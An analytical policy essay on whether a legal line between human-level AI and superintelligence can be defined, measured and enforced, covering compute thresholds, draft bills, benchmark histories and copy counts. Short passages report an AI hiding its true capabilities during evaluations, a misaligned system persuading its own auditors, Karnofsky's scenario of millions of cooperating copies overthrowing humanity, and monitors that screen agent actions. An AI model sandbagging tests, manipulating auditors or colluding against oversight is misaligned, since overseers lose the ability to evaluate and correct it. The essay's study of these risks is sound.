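# Permitting human-level AI while prohibiting superintelligence: whether the line can be held

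## What "human-level" and "superintelligent" mean, and what a line between them must do

Several of the largest technology companies are trying to build general AI, a single system that can do most kinds of mental work, unlike older AI programs that could only do one thing, such as play chess or recognize images. Many people who want the benefits of such a system also fear what would happen if it became far more capable than the people in charge of it. Governments could compromise by permitting general AI up to about human ability and forbidding anything beyond. Hospitals, laboratories and businesses would have machines that work like skilled staff, and nobody would build a superintelligence, which is an AI that far outperforms humans, including groups of experts, at essentially all cognitive tasks.

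*Four Phases of AGI*, an essay for policymakers, gives a short version of the plan. It defines a danger level as the general ability at which a misaligned system, one that pursues aims its makers did not intend, would leave humanity in serious trouble. Developers would build and use strong human-level systems below that level, while researchers look for safety techniques that would raise it. Developers would go above the danger level only after considerable progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. The plan would be hard to carry out because, as the essay notes, nobody yet knows how to measure general intelligence above the human range, work out which superhuman abilities are dangerous, or predict what a model will be able to do before its developers train it.

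### What counts as human level

Human-level AI usually means a general AI system that does most cognitive work about as well as a skilled person. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre made two objections to the phrase. First, people differ enormously in how well they do any mental task, so there is no single human level to measure against. Second, ability has many dimensions, and a machine can be far beyond us in some and well below us in others. His example, from early 2025, was that AI systems beat everyone at rapid arithmetic and memory tasks but still fell short in abstract reasoning.

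In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. They expect the first AI that reaches human level overall to be superhuman at many tasks already. Because of this unevenness, a law that permits human-level AI and no more would have to either allow superhuman ability in some fields or forbid the first human-level system too.

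Aguirre's own remedy was to grade general AI, with the warning that the grades are points on a continuous spectrum.

| Grade | What the system can do | Examples as of March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-competitive | Tasks at the level of an average person, sometimes better | OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 |
| Expert-competitive | Most tasks at the level of a human expert, with significant but limited autonomy | Possibly OpenAI's o3 with added tools, in mathematics, programming and some hard sciences |
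| Full AGI | Roughly all human intellectual tasks at or above expert level, autonomously, with efficient learning of new skills | None |
| Superintelligence | Far more than humans in all domains, including the combined expertise of many people | None |

Aguirre defines full artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that does essentially all human cognitive tasks, autonomously, at or above top expert level. No human meets that standard; he compares it to the combined abilities of a large collection of top experts. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" alone for something much more modest, a system at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, which is roughly the lowest grade in the table. According to leaked documents that Aguirre mentions, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion. An agreement to allow "AGI and no further" would permit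 very different machines depending on which definition its drafters had in mind.

Genewein and colleagues set a high and fairly concrete standard for superintelligence. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem using 2010 technology, and it must finish perhaps ten times sooner than they do. The date matters because human ability rises as tools improve. Without a fixed date, humans could pass any test of superintelligence by building one and using it to do the work. The gap between the median person and this standard is wide. A system that only matched experts across all fields would fall within it, and the DeepMind researchers concede that one could arguably call that a form of superintelligence too.

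They start from a formal measure, the Legg–Hutter score, which is an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones. The score of an agent π is the sum, over every task μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), where V is the reward the agent can expect to earn in the task and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the task. The score supports the idea that intelligence is a continuum with no natural break at the human level, but an inspector could not use it to test a product because no general procedure exists for computing K.

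### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarizes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it improves with more members or better organization. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, much as humans do work that other animals cannot. The forms suit different jobs. In the guide's example, a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner. Bostrom nevertheless thought that each form could eventually lead to the others. *Critique of Superintelligence Part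 1* objects that Bostrom never discusses the definition of intelligence in any depth and uses three different conceptions of it.

The three forms reveal a gap in the compromise, because "human-level" describes the quality of a system's work but not how fast it works or how many copies are running.

Both depend on computation, which engineers count in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. Training compute is the total computation developers use to train a model, which means adjusting its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Aguirre put training compute for the leading models of early 2025 at 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. If every person on Earth did one calculation every five seconds, they would take around a billion years to do that many.

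Inference compute is the computation that a finished model uses when it runs. By Aguirre's figures, the original GPT-4 needed about 560 trillion operations for each token (a word or piece of a word), so it would need a few quadrillion per second to keep pace with human thought. A copy is one running instance of a model, and many copies can run at once from the same trained weights. Genewein and colleagues point out that a copy's memory is also data, so operators can duplicate what it has learned as well as its weights.

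Extra inference compute can also improve the quality of the work, because some models do better on hard problems when they run longer. Aguirre estimated that o3 probably used 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each puzzle in a set that competent people solve in 10 to 100 seconds per puzzle. To match that speed, it would have to run at roughly 10^20 FLOP/s. A legal limit on training compute alone would not restrict how much compute a model uses at inference.

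### What a line needs

The line is the legal boundary between the most capable AI an agreement permits and the AI it prohibits. To last, it needs a definition that a court or an inspector can apply, a way to tell when a system is near it, a safety margin wide enough to allow for error, and parties who still want to stop when they reach it.

In September 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would require developers of large models to take part in a federal testing program. The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that meets all three of these conditions: it can work autonomously for long stretches toward broad objectives, it can "match or exceed" human performance across most domains or tasks, and it may be able to modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control.

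A year later, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of a coming bill by two other members of Congress, Sanders and Casar, proposed to ban superintelligence outright. Its definition kept "match or exceed", but required this only across "a broad range of domains or tasks" and did not require autonomy or self-modification. Under that wording, human-level AI is superintelligence, and a prosecutor could have argued that the ban covered even the lowest grade in Aguirre's table, and therefore products on sale in 2025.

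The bill that the sponsors unveiled on 23 September 2026 would instead ban a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The sponsors' press release, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, includes the phrase "across most domains". Because the new wording drops "match", human-level AI falls outside the permanent ban, though the bill would still pause the most advanced systems until a new regulator has written safety rules. The wording doesn't specify by how much a system must exceed human ability. A system slightly better than the average person at most things would qualify, even though it would be nowhere near outperforming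 ten thousand experts. The second test, the capacity to disempower humanity, is closer to the harm that the sponsors fear, but a court would have to judge whether a system had that capacity before it was ever used.

Counting operations avoids these arguments. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing program applies to any system trained with more than 10^26 operations, and an inspector can check a number like that against records. But computation is only a proxy for ability, and Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance about threefold each year, perhaps more. At that rate, a developer could use 10^26 operations to match performance that took nine times as many two years earlier. The senators foresaw some of this and let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving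 it.

Inspectors would also have to notice a system approaching the line, preferably before its developers finish it. Aguirre explains that more training compute reliably improves scores on clearly defined tests, but its effect on broader abilities is much harder to forecast. GPT-4's developers trained it to produce text and found that it had abilities they had neither predicted nor intended. Under the U.S. Senate bill, the Department of Energy would run classified evaluations, with expert teams attacking the models to find their weaknesses. But the bill's prohibition applies to deployment, so a dangerous model might already exist when inspectors first examine it. A model might also perform below its real ability during the test, and the senators' definition of "scheming behavior" includes hiding true capabilities.

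The safety margin is the distance between the legal limit and the level that the limit is meant to keep anyone from reaching. It has to be wide enough to allow for measurement errors, surprises in training and some cheating. Nobody knows how much room there is between human level and superintelligence. *Four Phases of AGI* compares the human-level range to visible light, a small part of the spectrum, but also gives a reason to expect plenty of room above it. Large corporations and governments employ from hundreds of thousands to tens of millions of people, so many orders of magnitude may separate a system that can outcompete one person from a system that can outcompete a society. The essay cites the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction that computers would match one human brain in 2023 and all human brains in 2050.

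Even a wide gap in ability between human-level AI and superintelligence can be crossed quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which multiplies growth in hardware by gains in algorithms, increases about tenfold a year. Ten years at that pace would multiply it by ten billion, enough to run ten billion copies of a system for every one that can run today. This extrapolates only computation, and ten billion copies might not produce as much useful thought as ten billion people. An agreement could also slow the growth, since part of it comes from investment. Even so, regulators may have only a few years to act, and less if they notice late.

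The remaining requirement is the willingness to stop. Governments may accept a limit while it is far away but change their minds once human-level systems are earning money and the next step promises more. Aguirre says companies stand to gain a large fraction of the world's $100 trillion in annual economic output, and he thinks governments fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage first. But *Four Phases of AGI* notes that society may want to stay with human-level systems for quite a while, because they fit easily into the existing workforce and are easier for people to understand. Several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, the Los Angeles Times reported. Their endorsements do not bind their employers. The same report says the bill is unlikely to pass Congress and describes President Trump as resistant to sweeping federal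 oversight.

### Four places to stop

Proposals differ in how early they would stop AI development. The most permissive would ban only superintelligence. Others would let developers reach about human ability, then stop or slow down so that safety research and government can catch up. Aguirre would ban full AGI, which combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system, and keep AI as a tool under human control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would halt development now. Because of "the uncertainty as to when further progress would produce ASI" (artificial superintelligence), it would require each party to forbid activities that materially advance toward ASI, as well as ASI itself.

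## How quickly machines have passed from human to superhuman skill

An agreement that stops AI near human ability needs time to work. If machines usually take decades to get from ordinary human skill to well beyond it, inspectors can watch them approach the limit and governments can debate what to do. If machines take months, they could pass a limit set in or just above the human range before anyone enforces it.

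### From the village idiot to Einstein

People usually rank intelligence on a scale from the village idiot to Einstein. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued in *My Childhood Role Model* that this scale is parochial. His own scale starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee, puts the village idiot and Einstein side by side, and continues far past them. He put the two men together because their brains have the same parts and differ by a few genetic tweaks at most, while any person's brain differs far more in design from a chimpanzee's. He left so much room above Einstein because evolution adapted human brains to hunting and arguing over food, and they need full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers. When he showed the scale at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein belonged much farther to the right.

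In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), Scott Alexander spelled out what Yudkowsky's scale would mean for AI forecasts. If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it might reach the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's on 2 January, too quickly for anyone to enforce a limit between the two.

But similar brains are weak evidence that the gap is easy to cross, as Grace (2015) argued in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*. She imagined a yard of rocket cars that look alike, though some do hundreds of miles per hour and others barely crawl. A slow car with a broken fuel tank may need only an afternoon's work, because it already contains nearly all the design work of a fast one, but an inventor whose first car has just passed two miles per hour may be two centuries from a rocket car. Similarly, harmful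 mutations would make people differ in ability however hard it was to design a better brain. Grace added that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, yet AI passed the level of the dead years ago without quickly surpassing the living.

### Four histories

Her argument removes a reason to think the human range is narrow, but it doesn't show how wide the range is. To measure it, Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, looked up how long machines took to cross it in particular skills.

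| Skill | Beginner level | Top human level | Years | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 | Elo rating |
| English draughts (checkers) | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 | Matches against people |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 | Estimated rank, then matches against people and other programs |
| Image recognition | 2012 | 2015 | 3 | Correct label among five guesses |

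Chess has the clearest measure of skill, the Elo rating, which estimates a player's strength from results against other rated players. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), Grace estimates that programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman play. She starts from a 1957 program that played at roughly the level of a beginner, about 800, though this starting point is shaky because it comes from a graph whose author apparently gave no source. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but one match does not prove greater strength overall, so she puts the end of the crossing in 2006. That year the program Rybka reached 2902, above Kasparov's 2851 and above 2882, the highest rating any person had reached by 2020.

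The draughts dates are even less reliable. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* relies mostly on Wikipedia, whose accounts contradict one another. The program Chinook became champion in 1994 without ever beating the reigning champion, Tinsley, who withdrew after six draws because he had cancer.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) uses informed guesses to place programs above human beginners by 1987. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player in May 2017, and by October a newer version could beat the May version in 89 games out of 100, so Grace treated 2017 as the year programs became the best players. Progress between those dates was uneven. According to Alexander on Slate Star Codex, no program had beaten a professional in a fair game as late as September 2015, but AlphaGo beat an 18-time world champion the following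 March. Regulators would have had decades of notice if they had drawn a line at amateur level, but only about six months if they had drawn it at professional level.

Image recognition is the fastest of the four, and its human standard is the weakest. The test uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. To set the beginner level, five people, AI Impacts staff and a few friends, took the test and got a median of 81% right. The program AlexNet passed that in 2012 with about 85%. For the trained level, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) relies on a single annotator who had learned many of the categories and erred on 5.1% of pictures. A program narrowly beat that in 2015. The blog post *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition* disputes this crossing because people's errors often come from fine distinctions such as dog breeds.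 It cites a later study that accepted several labels for a picture and separated fine categories from coarse ones, in which the median person scored 99% and the best model 95%.

For single skills, then, the record fits Hofstadter's picture better than Yudkowsky's. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* concludes that the human range is large compared with the range of ability below it, and points out that the best people often do many times better than mediocre ones. In the Putnam mathematics competition it looked at, a third of the entrants scored zero and one scored 100. But most of its cases are board games, and it allows that general intelligence may behave differently.

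The choice of cases may also make the human range look wider than it is. A reader of Alexander's essay observed that people hold contests with computers only where both sides have a chance, which rules out tasks like compiling spreadsheets. People rarely write histories of skills, such as arithmetic, in which machines went from useless to unbeatable almost at once. The time machines take to cross the human range also depends on how fast AI is improving, as well as on how wide the range is. If effective compute now grows about tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, developers today could cross a range as wide as that of chess in much less than 49 years.

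### Crossings since 2022

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research organization, tried to date the move from human to superhuman skill in general AI systems. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, had already placed AI models and benchmarks (standard tests) on a common scale. The lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* added groups of people to that scale as though they were models, using published scores from earlier studies.

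| Group | Score on the scale | When the leading models reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Average person (mostly online crowd workers) | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist (such as a PhD student in another field) | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (projected) |

If the projection holds, AI will have gone from the level of the average person to that of the top performers on technical and scientific tests in just under five years. The scores also suggest that much of the human range lies above ordinary expertise, since the top performers are as far above the domain experts as the experts are above the average person. The gap between experts and top performers is the least certain part of the scale. Most groups have only two to four scores, and the top performers' placement is based on an olympiad gold medallist's result on a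 set of mathematics problems and the best player's result on a test called GeoBench.

Models have since mastered some of the hardest tests faster than the projection would suggest. One is FrontierMath, a set of research-grade mathematics problems that the lab counted among the hardest benchmarks on its scale. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the most difficult part of FrontierMath, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI had corrected the set and reduced it to 43 problems, but the corrections could explain only a small part of the rise.

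ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. At its release in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the measure that *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) treats as like-for-like. It scored 99.9% the same day with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the test. That harness used features OpenAI had designed for managing what the model keeps in view. Whether AI has reached the human level on this test therefore depends on which harness an inspector accepts.

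### Why passing a test is different from passing people

Benchmarks compare AI and people on tasks chosen because they have clear answers and are easy to mark. Margondai, Rader and colleagues found in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) that AI passed expert scores on a growing number of these tasks between 2023 and 2026, including graduate-level science questions and structured medical diagnosis. They also found that people keep decisive advantages in working reliably over long stretches, solving truly new problems, knowing what they don't know and learning from few examples. AI's record in open-ended research is also more mixed than its scores on set problems.

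A person who can solve a doctoral chemistry problem can almost certainly answer a common-sense question about where objects are in a room, but the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab warns that AI models often succeed at tasks people find hard and fail at ones people find easy. The lab had to drop 8 of its 38 benchmarks because their designers had made them easy for people and hard for AI. When it put them back, the average person ranked above the domain experts. A scale whose rankings change this much depending on which tests it includes cannot be measuring a single general ability. *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, describes the same unevenness within one subject. A model that outdoes people on advanced mathematics sometimes fails elementary-school problems, and may answer a question perfectly in one wording but struggle with it in another.

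This is also a difficulty for Yudkowsky's scale and Hofstadter's version of it, which both rank minds along a line. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that without such a ranking, it makes no sense to say that intelligence grows exponentially. If AI's abilities don't fall along a line, AI will pass people in one field after another, over years, and there may never be a day when it goes from below human level to above it.

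There is also a gap between doing well on tests and doing a real job. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) calls it fundamentally flawed to try to predict automation by building ever more complex benchmarks, even when hundreds of experts help make the tasks realistic. The lab similarly cautions, about its own result, that an expert-level score does not mean a model can replace an expert, whose work involves ambiguity, other people and long projects that tests leave out.

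The tasks that AI still does badly should not reassure a regulator very much. The ARC-AGI tests are built from tasks that people do easily and AI does badly, yet the leading score on the newest one rose from almost zero to 62.7% in about six months. A weakness that keeps a system below human level overall, and therefore legal, could disappear between inspections.

### Whether progress slows at the human level

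There is no obvious reason why machines should be harder to improve around human level. Aguirre writes that human intelligence "is by no means a limit", since artificial systems could run hundreds of times faster, hold far more in mind at once and work in much larger groups. Progress in chess supports this. On AI Impacts' figures, programs gained about 43 Elo points a year between 1957 and 2006, while they were passing through the human range. By July 2020 the best had a rating of 3558, which works out at about 47 points a year after they left that range. Programs did reach a limit of a kind in draughts, when researchers proved in 2007 that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, but that limit came from the rules of the game, not the skill of human players.

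A serious reply is that the human level is special because of where AI comes from. People design the systems, and they may find it harder to improve a machine once they can no longer follow or judge its work. The systems also learn largely from what people have written, so a model that became very good at imitating human experts could still have nobody better to copy.

Go shows how developers can escape the second problem. One version of AlphaGo trained only by playing against itself, and it won 89 out of 100 games against an earlier version that had beaten a champion. Self-play works because the rules determine who has won, so a program can learn from its own games without human examples. Much of mathematics and programming is similar, because a computer can check a formal proof or test a piece of code. Results in diplomacy, management and most of social science can't be checked so quickly,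 so if progress slows at the human level anywhere, it should be in these fields. The first problem, that human researchers may struggle to improve what they can't follow, lasts only as long as humans do most of the research.

Even if the human range is wide, machines might cross it quickly. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander suggested that the histories make sense if people are so far beyond other animals that even the differences between people are large. Steady progress would then take a long time to cross the human range in common sense or political skill, as it did in chess. But evolution covered the whole distance from chimpanzee to human in a short time, which suggested to him that, past some point, general intelligence may be easy to increase by adding more of the same ingredients. He compared it to a hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but then easy to make bigger. He admitted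 that this did not match AI progress in 2017, when each better chess engine or self-driving car took a lot of work.

### Persuasion and forecasting

In some skills, machines may have little room to surpass humans. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) distinguish intelligence from power and attribute most of humanity's power over the world to its accumulated tools and knowledge. They see AI as another tool that people can use, so they predict that AI on its own will not meaningfully outperform people working with AI in areas like forecasting and persuasion. If they are right, a superintelligence would have much less of an advantage over human institutions than its name suggests, and a line just below it would matter less. *AI is not normal technology* argues that events have refuted the predictions about forecasting and persuasion or soon will.

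*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on persuasion, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a human or an AI persuader, without being told which. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group who chatted with an AI about something neutral.

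| Human persuaders | Their effect (percentage points) | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. No individual persuader's estimated effect was above the AI average. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person over the control group, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had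 raised money for that charity for years.

The most informative result is that the AI did exactly as well as the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed. Normally it wrote about 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Its advantage seems to come from making more checkable claims, about 37 per conversation at its normal pace against 12 when slowed, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than their accuracy did. This gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support, because the AI was no better than a very good human at similar length and speed. But nobody who uses AI to persuade has a reason to slow it down, and a legal definition of human level based only on the quality of an argument would miss the AI's entire advantage.

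The experiments also leave the prediction about people working with AI untested, since the debaters had no AI help and could not paste in text. The stakes were low, the conversations were all in writing, and the effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared for both. Even so, the researchers worry that a misaligned system could use such an advantage on the people who audit it, who would include any inspectors an agreement relied on.

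AI has improved quickly at forecasting during 2026. In February, Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting contests, reported that people were still ahead and projected that AI would pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems had reached parity with superforecasters, the small group with the best records. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

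These results are less decisive than they sound. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen, one of the competing AI companies, explains that parity here means statistically indistinguishable, and compares the tournaments to exhibition matches. He thinks AI's main strength is the amount of work it can do, since half an hour of its research would take him a week. That is close to what the persuasion experiments found. He adds that top human forecasters already use AI to find information, so some of the people the machines beat in September may have been using it themselves.

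Forecasters in these contests mostly predict whether something will happen. Governments more often need to know what will happen if they adopt a policy, and AI seems weaker on these conditional questions. It did significantly worse on them when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year ago, and experts consulted for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* still think it is behind the top superforecasters.

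Both sides of this dispute would expect AI to match the best human forecasters at some point. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the future is too uncertain for anyone to do much better, AI's scores should stop rising at about this point. But people differ a great deal in forecasting skill. In research from 2015, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were as reliable as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. If AI's scores keep rising through 2027, forecasting will turn out to be more like chess, in which the best human players were far below the limit of possible skill.

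## What one human-level model becomes when it is copied and sped up

A law that permits human-level AI will probably describe what a single copy of a model can do, but the model's owner has little reason to run only one. The developer pays for training once and after that pays only for the computing power each copy uses. Aguirre adds that AI, unlike human staff, doesn't tire, runs faster if the operator gives it more computing power, and communicates at machine speed. Developers can also duplicate what one copy has learned, and merge networks so that one gains another's skills.

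His "bare baseline" for superintelligence is a large number of full AGIs that run at 100 times human speed, remember enormous amounts and coordinate very well. If a law permitted a somewhat weaker model and put no limit on its use, a company could approach the forbidden level by buying more computers, without training anything new.

### How many copies the training machines can run

If a developer trains a model with 10^27 FLOP over 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the machines have to do about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. After training, the developer can use the same machines to run the model. The number of copies they could run at human speed is 1.2 × 10^20 divided by the FLOP/s that one copy needs.

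| Basis for the cost of one copy | FLOP/s per copy | Copies at once |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3, solving puzzles as fast as a person | 10^20 | About 1 |
| Text at the speed of human thought, high estimate | 10^16 | About 12,000 |
| Text at the speed of human thought, low estimate | 10^15 | About 120,000 |
| Llama 405B, a cheaper model about as able as GPT-4 | 3 × 10^14 | About 390,000 |

All four figures come from Aguirre, who offers the estimates for text only "very, very roughly". They may be far too high. He starts from 560 trillion operations per token for GPT-4, but a model usually needs about two operations per weight per token, which would give GPT-4 280 trillion weights. Elsewhere he writes that such models have up to trillions of weights. A model with one trillion weights would need about 14 trillion FLOP/s to produce seven tokens a second, his estimate of the pace of human thought,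 so the machines could run about eight million copies. Real machines would run fewer, because chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

The number of copies therefore ranges from one to millions, largely depending on how long the model has to think. If the first human-level system costs as much to run as o3 did on those puzzles, copying will add almost nothing at first, but at the threefold yearly gain from algorithms that Genewein and colleagues estimate, the same machines could run about 240 copies after five years. If the system is cheap to run, its developer has the equivalent of a large company's workforce on the day training ends. A regulator who knows only the training compute can't tell which case to expect.

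### From a company to a country

In 2022 the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky argued in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI could defeat humanity without being far cleverer than people, as many warnings had assumed it would need to be. He imagined an AI that could do only what a person working remotely from a computer can do. Using figures adapted from a report by Ajeya Cotra, he assumed it would take 10^30 FLOP to train and 10^14 FLOP/s to run. At that rate, the computing power used for training would provide 10^16 seconds of work, or about 300 million years, enough to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to fit more copies onto it.

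One objection is that many companies and governments would have AI, so each would keep the others in check. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky calls this reasonable for many stories about new military technology, but he thinks it fails if the AI systems have different goals from people and are willing to cooperate with one another. He assumes for the sake of argument that they are trying to overthrow humanity, so his argument covers what a huge number of copies could do, but not how likely they are to try. His argument also depends on a training run a thousand times larger than the one in the example above.

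Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, used a similar picture to explain the benefits of powerful AI. In a 2024 essay quoted in e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei's Vision*, he wrote that the resources used to train a model could run millions of instances of it at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, which he summed up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He repeated the figures in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 and expected computer clusters to be large enough for this by about 2027. Fortune (2026) reports that he now asks readers to imagine a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. In theory, a million copies at 50 times human speed would do as much thinking as 50 million people.

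At the speeds Amodei gives, a system does a year of human thinking in about four days to five weeks. If an inspector visited every three months, the system would do the equivalent of 2.5 to 25 years of human work between visits. Amodei adds that the physical world and other software may respond too slowly for the copies to keep up this pace; a cell culture, for example, grows at the same rate however fast the system thinks.

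Copies of an expert-level model could approach Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence, which is to outperform what tens of thousands of experts could do in a decade, in perhaps a tenth of the time. Ten thousand experts put in 100,000 years of work over a decade. A person works about 2,000 hours a year and a copy can work 8,760, so 120,000 copies would put in over 500,000 working years in a single year, and 12,000 copies would put in about 53,000. This comparison holds only if a copy gets as much done in an hour as an expert does, and if ten years of work on one problem can be done in one year.

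### What companies ran in 2026

Companies already run AI in these numbers, though not yet AI that matches people at everything. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Aditya Soni, Reuters, September 2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. An agent is a copy that takes actions to complete a task instead of just answering questions. An automatic monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. Of more than a billion decisions that month, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000.

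Machines do nearly all the supervising of the agents' work. According to Anthropic's own figures, reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a second system examines the work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. About 50 of those reach a human.

Copies of Claude worked together to rewrite Bun, a program that developers use to run JavaScript software. Bun had 535,496 lines in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and its creator wanted it in Rust, whose tools catch many memory errors automatically. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year. The copies took 11 days under Sumner's supervision, with about 64 running at once at the peak.

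Sumner first spent about three hours drafting a translation guide with Claude and tried the method on three files. Then, for each file, one copy of Claude wrote the translation, two reviewed it for faults and a fourth corrected it. The reviewers saw only the changed code, without the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. Afterwards the copies worked through the failures in Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks. The new version broke 19 things that had worked before, all of which Sumner says his team has fixed. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so outside evidence is useful. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer not involved in the project, found signs in July that the Rust version was running on millions of devices.

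Most of the gain came from running many copies for long hours. If 64 copies worked throughout, they put in about 16,900 hours, compared with about 6,000 for three engineers in a year. By Sumner's estimate, then, each copy of Claude did about a third as much per hour as an engineer would have. Each copy wrote about 11 tokens a second, which is not far above Aguirre's figure for human thought and much slower than the AI in the persuasion experiments. The copies were probably slower than that AI partly because they spent time waiting. Sumner mentions tests that take more than a minute, and he banned slow commands while the copies were translating.

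The work cost about $165,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers, or roughly $10 per copy per hour. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment, published by Anthropic in April 2026, that allows a second estimate of the hourly cost. Nine agents worked on an open-ended problem in AI safety, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and posting their findings to a shared forum. In a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the performance gap that the task measured. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, or about $22 per agent per hour.

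These prices give a rough check on the table. If a chip that does 10^15 FLOP/s rents for about $3 an hour, then $10 to $22 pays for three to seven chips. The machines in the example could run roughly 15,000 to 35,000 such copies. That is within the range of Aguirre's estimates for text and far above the single copy of o3, even though these agents did long, difficult work. Unless the first human-level model is much more expensive to run than the models of 2026, its developer will have thousands of copies from the start.

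### Why a thousand copies may be worth less than a thousand people

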